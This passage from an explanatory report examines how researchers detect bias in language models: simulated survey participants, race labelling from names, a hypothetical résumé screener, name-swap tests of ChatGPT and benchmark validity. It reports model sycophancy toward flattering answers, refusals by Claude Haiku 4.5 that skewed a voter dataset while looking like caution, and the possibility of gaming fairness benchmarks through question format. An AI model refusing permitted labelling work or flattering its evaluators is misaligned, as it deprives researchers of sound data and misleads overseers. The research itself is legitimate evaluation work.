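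The researchers used these models in place of human readers, so their results may not apply to people. The results apply more directly to an auditor who uses a model to review another model's reasons. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a related weakness in the general-purpose models they studied, which chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

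### Simulated research participants

Social scientists face a similar problem when they use language models in place of human participants. A researcher might tell a model to answer survey questions as a 60-year-old Black woman with a college degree, then repeat this for thousands of other invented people. This costs much less than recruiting real people.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, review how researchers justify using language models to simulate human subjects. Some ask human judges to tell simulated answers from real ones, and treat the judges' failure as evidence that the simulation is valid. Others cite the model's explanations of its choices. Both methods rely on how convincing the text is, so they have the same weakness as judging a screener by its stated reasons.

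People may even find a simulated answer convincing because it is stereotyped. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which models playing members of a group gave answers closer to what outsiders expected of the group than to what its members said. Judges from outside the group could easily mistake such answers for realistic ones.

Simulations reproduce many real findings. The largest comparison Hullman and colleagues describe covered 156 studies. Models matched up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. For socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, the share of main effects they reproduced fell from 77% to 42%. Simulated answers also tend to vary less than real ones, which can make a small difference between groups look more certain than it is.

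Accurate individual answers do not guarantee an accurate comparison of groups. If a researcher uses simulated answers to estimate the gap between groups $A$ and $B$, then

$$\text{estimated gap} = \text{true gap} + (\bar{\varepsilon}_A - \bar{\varepsilon}_B),$$

where $\bar{\varepsilon}_A$ and $\bar{\varepsilon}_B$ are the model's average errors for each group. Suppose it overstates the donations of one party's supporters by $2 and understates the other's by $2. With equal numbers in each party, its average error is zero, but the gap is wrong by $4. If the second party's supporters really give $3 more, the simulation will show them giving $1 less. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which labels that were 90% accurate led to an estimate with a bias of about 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

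In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared how 193 people and five open-weight models stereotype 50 identity groups. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black women and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively. The models also matched people's answers less closely for some groups than for others.

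A simulated participant is meant to answer as a real one would, and the models failed to do this. Their ratings could still be closer to what some participants privately believed, because people may hide their prejudices in surveys.

The remedy that Hullman and colleagues favour is to collect some human answers and use them to correct the simulated ones. In its simplest form,

$$\text{corrected average} = \text{average simulated answer} + \text{average of (human} - \text{simulated)},$$

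where the last term comes from questions that both people and the model answered. In the donation example, researchers who did this separately for each party would subtract $2 from one average and add $2 to the other. They would need enough real people from both parties to estimate these corrections. This limits the appeal of simulation for studying groups that are hard to reach, which some researchers see as one of its main advantages.

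### Refusals that distort a dataset

Researchers also use models to label data, for example by inferring race from the names of voters or authors. Models sometimes refuse, and a pattern of refusals can distort the results even though each one can look like reasonable caution about a sensitive subject.

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested tools that infer race from names on 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct for 89.3% of the voters it labelled as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, the highest rate of any tool in the study. But it labelled only about half of the voters who belonged to these four groups. On the voters Haiku labelled, the conventional program pyethnicity was correct 90.0% of the time, and it labelled everyone else too. Haiku's apparent advantage came from labelling mostly voters whose names were easy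 to classify.

Haiku left 75.0% of Black voters and 67.5% of White voters unlabelled, but only 29.4% of Asian and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. A researcher who used its labels would conclude that 9.7% of the sample was Black, when the true figure was 25%.

Refusals also distorted comparisons between groups. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but Haiku's labels overstated this gap by 6.0 years. Pipal and colleagues could divide the error exactly because they knew every voter's race:

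$$\underbrace{6.0}_{\text{total error}} = \underbrace{1.6}_{\text{wrong labels}} + \underbrace{4.4}_{\text{missing labels}}.$$

Haiku tended to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were unusually young. Reweighting the labelled voters to match the racial mix of the sample would not fix this, because the distortion lies within each racial group.

Small changes to the request also changed which voters the model labelled. Adding the voter's county gave the model more evidence about race but cut the share of voters it labelled to 31.1%, perhaps because the request looked more like a question about an identifiable person. With one alternative wording, the model refused to label 99% of names.

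Filling in the missing labels with pyethnicity's almost eliminated the error in the age gap but worsened the estimate of the gap in party registration. Black voters in the sample were 52.9 percentage points more likely than White voters to be registered Democrats. Haiku's labels understated this gap by 19.1 points, and the combined labels by 26.2. A statistical method that used probabilities of race instead of single labels, and estimated race and party together, came within 3 points. It is not a general solution, because it depends on assumptions that researchers would have to check for each new dataset and outcome.

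## How investigators can tell the mechanisms apart

Counting decisions can show a gap between groups, but not its cause. Investigators can narrow down the cause by changing one part of the situation at a time, because proxies, population mismatches and relational effects respond to different changes.

| Possible cause | Test that can expose it | Result that points to it | What the test can miss |
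|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Change one cue at a time in otherwise identical inputs, using several cues for each group | The output changes with the cue | Cues nobody thought to change, and faults that affect both versions equally |
| Population mismatch | Compare error rates by group on a sample of real users, with answers checked by people who know the subject | One group gets more wrong answers | The reason for the errors, and groups too small to measure |
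| Relational effect of a conversation | Make the same request alone, after a neutral conversation and after the suspect one; also run whole dialogues | The output changes with what came before | Effects that depend on how real users would have replied |
| Relational effect of a comparison | Have the model judge items alone and then side by side, in shuffled order | The gap appears or widens side by side | The effect of rivals that the test left out |
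| Relational effect on the people who use the output | Hide the output from decision-makers in a random half of cases | Their decisions differ between the halves | Effects that appear only once the decisions become training data |

Paired inputs need several cues because, as Tonneau and colleagues found, different cues to the same group can point in opposite directions. They also need a rule for deciding when two outputs differ, which is easy for scores but hard for written answers. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the answers' meanings and treats a large enough difference as a possible fault. The paper acknowledges that different answers can both be appropriate and that this method can miss subtle bias. For example, two letters to loan applicants could be almost identical except that one contains "approved" and the other "rejected".

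### Diagnosing the résumé screener

To find the cause of the screener's six-point gap, the hospital should first score the same résumés several times without changing anything, which will show how much the scores vary by chance. It can then take these steps:

1. Score each résumé by itself in a new conversation, with memory off. If the gap disappears, the cause is relational. The hospital can then restore the recruiter's complaint, a neutral message of similar length, or the other nine résumés, one at a time, to see which brings the gap back.
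2. If a gap remains, replace signs of foreign origin with similar details that do not suggest it, such as fluent French in place of fluent Tagalog. If the scores rise, the screener is probably using those signs as proxies.
3. If a gap still remains, keep the Philippine licence on the résumé but add a sentence explaining what it qualifies the holder to do. If this closes the gap, the screener lacked information about the licence, which points to a population mismatch.

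In the third step, explaining the Philippine licence is more informative than replacing it with an American one. A replacement might raise the score because the model knows more about the American licence, or because the Philippine one had revealed where the applicant came from. An explanation supplies the missing knowledge without hiding the applicant's origin.

Investigators can also compare the screener's scores with results on the practical test. If the screener takes six points off every immigrant's score, it will still rank immigrants correctly among themselves. If it has too little information about their qualifications, its scores may be erratic and predict test results less well for immigrants than for native-born applicants. This comparison is not conclusive, because a model that consistently undervalued one licence could also lower every immigrant's score by about the same amount.

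The causes can also interact. Suppose the recruiter's complaint lowers a score by four points when the résumé mentions Tagalog, but has no effect otherwise. Removing either the complaint or the mention of Tagalog would recover all four points, so attributing two points to each would make no sense. The hospital can detect this interaction by comparing scores with both present, with each alone, and with neither.

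These steps identify what the screener responds to, but not where it learned to do so. If the screener was trained on managers' ratings, the hospital should also check whether managers rated immigrants lower than non-immigrants who did equally well on the practical test.

### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose the hospital interviews everyone who scores above a cut-off. Changing a cue alters the decision for 10% of résumés, and the changes leave one group with an interview rate 3.7 percentage points lower. This is the size of the religion effect that Arcuschin and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. The number of pairs needed to detect such a gap is roughly

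$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{d}{g^2} = 7.84 \times \frac{0.10}{0.037^2} \approx 570,$$

where $d$ is the share of pairs with different decisions and $g$ is the gap. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap.

A few spot checks are therefore very unlikely to show whether the model is biased. In 20 pairs, the hospital should expect only two with different decisions. Even if every difference went against the same group, the hospital would need at least six for significance at the 5% level, and the chance of that many in 20 pairs is about 1%.

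Random variation in the model's answers increases the number of pairs needed, because it adds differences in both directions without widening the gap. If 20% of pairs differed, the hospital would need about 1,150 pairs. It would also need more pairs if it tested several cues. If four cues had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 19%. A standard correction raises the requirement from 570 pairs to about 815 for each cue. The pairs should come from different résumés, because scoring the same 57 résumés ten times would give little evidence about other applicants.

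Comparing scores can take far fewer pairs than comparing decisions. If a cue lowers scores by an average of three points, and the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of ten, about 87 pairs are enough to detect the effect.

### Swapping names in real ChatGPT requests

A hospital can test a model on a single task, but people use a general chatbot for thousands of tasks. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, is the main study of bias in a deployed chatbot. It tested whether ChatGPT answers users differently depending on their names. First-person fairness means fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to someone the chatbot is judging. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time, often because its memory feature had stored it.

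The researchers took the first message from real chats and had models answer it again with different names in memory or in the user's profile. A longer version of the paper, by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), describes 1.1 million English messages, most of them sorted into 66 common tasks. Each of the 350 names suggested a man or a woman, and most also suggested an Asian, Black, Hispanic or White user. The study covered six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

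One public request was for "5 simple projects for ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested education projects about half the time when the user was called Ashley, but 5% of the time when the user was called Anthony. Changing "5" to "some" in the request eliminated the difference.

Because answers vary, an unbiased model will sometimes give Ashley an education answer and Anthony an engineering one by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of the reverse pattern. If $p$ is the chance that a woman's name gets the education answer and $q$ is the chance that a man's does, the net rate is

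$$p(1-q) - q(1-p) = p - q.$$

For Ashley and Anthony this is about 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45, assuming the grader treats every such pair as a harmful stereotype. If both names had a 50% chance of either answer, each pattern would occur in a quarter of pairs and the two would cancel out.

GPT-4o graded the pairs so that people did not have to read large numbers of private chats. The researchers first removed personal details and published only overall statistics and general descriptions. The examples they published or showed to human raters came from two public collections of chats.

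When the researchers first told the grader which group had received each answer, it labelled almost any difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the group labels. They fixed this by hiding the groups and asking which answer, if either, would be the stereotypical one to give to a woman. They also had the grader assess each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

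Answers did not differ significantly between groups in qualities such as accuracy or clarity. On random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. Rates were highest for open-ended writing. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when writing stories, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. In four models tested on tasks chosen for showing bias, the rates before reinforcement learning were roughly 3 to 12 times as high as after it. Preference tuning, which can make a model more sycophantic, may therefore also reduce stereotyping.

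The grader also checked for milder patterns. It rated GPT-4o mini's explanations as simpler for women's names in about 53% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. But its ratings of simple language correlated only 0.48 with people's ratings, so readers might not notice this difference.

The gender result is the most reliable. On a sample of 50 pairs, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.86 with the average human rating. For comparisons with White names, the correlations were 0.75 for Asian names, 0.67 for Black names and 0.34 for Hispanic names, so the finding that racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes is less certain. For Hispanic names, Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.69, about twice GPT-4o's figure. This is an exception to Eloundou and colleagues' conclusion that graders from other companies did not agree with people substantially better.

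How a model receives the name can also affect how much it stereotypes. Eloundou and colleagues found about twice as much gender stereotyping in GPT-4o mini when the name was in memory as when it was in the user's profile. The profile came with an instruction that it was irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may explain the difference.

### Why whole conversations are hard to replay

The researchers replayed only first messages because a different reply can change what the user says next. Suppose a user named Anthony received ideas for electronic circuits and then asked which resistor to buy. If the replay with the name Ashley suggests finger painting instead, the question about resistors no longer makes sense, and nobody knows what the user would have asked. The study therefore cannot detect bias that builds up over several turns.

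Name swaps also miss differences in how people write and what they write about. Zhou and colleagues found that requests in weaker English got worse answers, and Neplenbroek and colleagues found that an earlier topic could change salary advice. Both kinds of difference would remain if every user had the same name, so the low rates in OpenAI's study do not show that ChatGPT serves all groups equally well. OpenAI accepts in *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* that information besides names probably affects fairness too.

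Investigators can avoid the branching problem by having a language model write the user's later messages. In one set-up, *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) gives a simulated user a goal and demographic details, and instructs the assistant to follow the course of the original conversation. That instruction keeps the replay close to the original, but a bias test could not use it because it would suppress the differences the test is meant to detect. Simulated users also behave differently from real ones, as Seshadri and colleagues found.

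A randomised trial would avoid both problems. Researchers could vary the information a chatbot receives about consenting users, let those users hold real conversations with it and compare the outcomes. Each person would take part in only one version of a conversation, so the trial would need many more people than a paired test needs pairs.

### Later tests of deployed chatbots

Since the OpenAI study, researchers have begun to test chatbots in real users' accounts. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025), ChatGPT users pasted 13 questions into their own accounts, each in a new chat. The researchers also asked about the users' stored memories and custom instructions. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) summarises the finding that the same prompt can produce different answers in real ChatGPT or Gemini sessions than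 in direct calls to a model that has no information about the user. Testing in real accounts captures real personalisation, which a test with an invented name cannot. But real accounts differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which stored detail changed an answer.

Memory can change a model's performance as well as its recommendations. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) added user profiles to the memories of 15 models, then tested how well the models understood emotions. Performance changed significantly in 11 models and fell in nearly all of those 11. It recommends that developers check for accuracy gaps between groups before adding a memory feature, using questions whose correct answer does not depend on the user.

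OpenAI still uses a version of its name test, which it describes in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6. The user gives a name, the model replies with a greeting, and the user then makes a request, such as for a fairytale. The test uses over 600 prompts that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. Because these prompts are about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, OpenAI divides the score by ten to estimate the bias in normal use.

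That division assumes that the ratio between the rates of bias on difficult and ordinary prompts is the same for the new model. This may be wrong, because OpenAI chose the difficult prompts based on an older model's failures. Suppose a new model shows bias on 1% of these prompts and 0.3% of ordinary requests. Dividing by ten would give 0.1%, a third of the true figure. The test is useful for checking whether old faults have returned, but a new sample of ordinary requests would give a better estimate of current bias.

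A search for bias has a similar limit. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) looked for differences in how AI agents chose between two options when they played members of different groups. The researchers generated new scenarios as the search went on and did not correct for the number of tests. They acknowledge that the atlas identifies cases of bias but does not show how common or harmful they are.

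No single organisation is well placed to run all these tests. A chatbot's developer can vary the contents of its memory on a large scale, but a hospital knows its own applicants and how they did on the practical test. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that developers study how their design choices affect fairness and disclose whom they serve, and that businesses deploying the models test them more rigorously, since these businesses are closer to the users. Outside researchers can run paired inputs without anyone's help, but they need to know whom the developers serve to tell whether their test population matches the real one.

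### Whether standard benchmarks predict bias in use

Many developers rely instead on benchmarks, which make it easy to compare models. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such scores predict bias in longer, more realistic writing. The standard test measured whether a model was more likely to follow a phrase such as "accountant is" with a male or a female word. The realistic tasks were to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a given job, a profile of a product's typical user, and a short exercise for people learning English.

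Let $p^m_o$ and $p^f_o$ be the shares of male and female results for occupation $o$, out of $O$ occupations. Two of the three measures were

$$\text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o |p^m_o-p^f_o|, \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o (p^m_o-p^f_o).$$

A higher neutrality score means more bias, despite the name. If a model made every engineer a man and every nurse a woman, its neutrality score for these two jobs would be 1, the worst possible, but its skew would be 0 because the two differences cancel. The third measure, stereotype, is the share of results that match the usual gender for a job minus the share that go against it.

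The table shows how closely the ranking of models on the standard test matched their ranking on each realistic task. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

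The standard test predicted results on the realistic tasks poorly, with an average correlation of 0.12. The realistic tasks did not predict one another well either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter version was the least biased on all three measures in the standard test. It was the least biased in only three of the nine realistic comparisons, the same rate expected from picking a size at random.

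This evidence is weaker than it seems, because only seven models had scores on both the standard and realistic tests. With so few models, a correlation would typically vary by about 0.4 in either direction by chance, and would need to reach about 0.79 to be significant. The results are therefore compatible with a moderate relationship or none. The ranking method is also odd, since it counted the lowest skew as the least biased even when it was negative, so a model that made nearly everyone a woman would have ranked first.

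Lum and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet justify using standard benchmarks as reliable substitutes for realistic tests, and their data support this. The data do not show that every benchmark is useless, because the study covered only gender and occupation in models from before 2025. The researchers also wrote the prompts for the realistic tasks themselves and did not measure effects on readers.

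Benchmarks have other weaknesses. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 of them, on many subjects besides bias. About half of the benchmark papers discussed whether the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and nearly all had a weakness in at least one area. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) found unbalanced samples and labelling flaws in many widely used bias datasets.

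The wording and format of a question can also change the result, as "5" and "some" did for Ashley and Anthony. *BiAxisBias* (2026) studies this by testing for the same stereotype with questions posed in different ways. If a model's score depends heavily on the format, a developer could make the model look fair just by choosing a favorable one.

### Reconciling tests that disagree

Two tests of the same bias can disagree without either being wrong. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether language models affect women's chances of being hired. One study finds that models strongly associate men's names with jobs such as surgeon and women's names with jobs such as nurse. Another finds that a model gives men's and women's résumés similar scores when their quality is comparable.

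The researchers propose a framework called EcoLevels, which sorts tests into three levels:

| Level | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Links words or ideas without a practical task | Pair "Jane" and "Jack" with "nurse" and "surgeon" |
| Task-dependent decision | Makes a choice in an artificial situation | Say whether a girl or a boy who stayed after class is bad at maths |
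| Naturalistic output | Does something a real user might request | Write a cover letter or score a résumé |

An investigator first defines the question and then chooses a type of test that matches it. Morehouse and colleagues call this match between test and purpose "ecological validity". Of the 24 tests of gender bias they reviewed, 12 measured associations and seven used naturalistic output. Someone studying how a model links gender with work should use an association test, while someone studying unequal treatment of applicants should use a test based on naturalistic output.

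The two studies may disagree because one measures word associations and the other measures how models treat résumés. Morehouse and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned models to treat résumés fairly without removing the underlying associations. A simpler explanation is that a résumé contains qualifications that can outweigh the name, while in a word-pairing test the name is almost the only information the model has. Researchers could separate the two explanations by running both tests on the same model before and after tuning.

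EcoLevels also leads to four predictions. For a given model, tests at the same level should agree more closely than tests at different levels. Associations should reflect the real make-up of the workforce more closely than other outputs do. Models should differ most where developers have intervened most. Biases should be weaker for prominent groups and high-stakes subjects, such as race in hiring, than for traits such as weight or disability.

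The evidence so far gives these predictions little support. Lum and colleagues found that realistic tasks agreed with one another about as poorly as they did with the standard test, although they compared rankings across models, which is not quite what the first prediction is about. Hiring is an obvious target for developers, yet Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic details to a hiring test made racial gaps larger. So even a naturalistic test can miss a bias if it leaves out details that matter in practice.

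The levels also overlap, since completing a sentence could count as an association or a task, depending on the instructions. A more basic objection is that investigators could skip the classification and test a model on the job it will do. Morehouse and colleagues agree that this is reasonable when the job is narrow, as it is for the hospital's screener. They defend EcoLevels for general-purpose chatbots, whose developers cannot test every use and need some basis for predicting which results will carry over.
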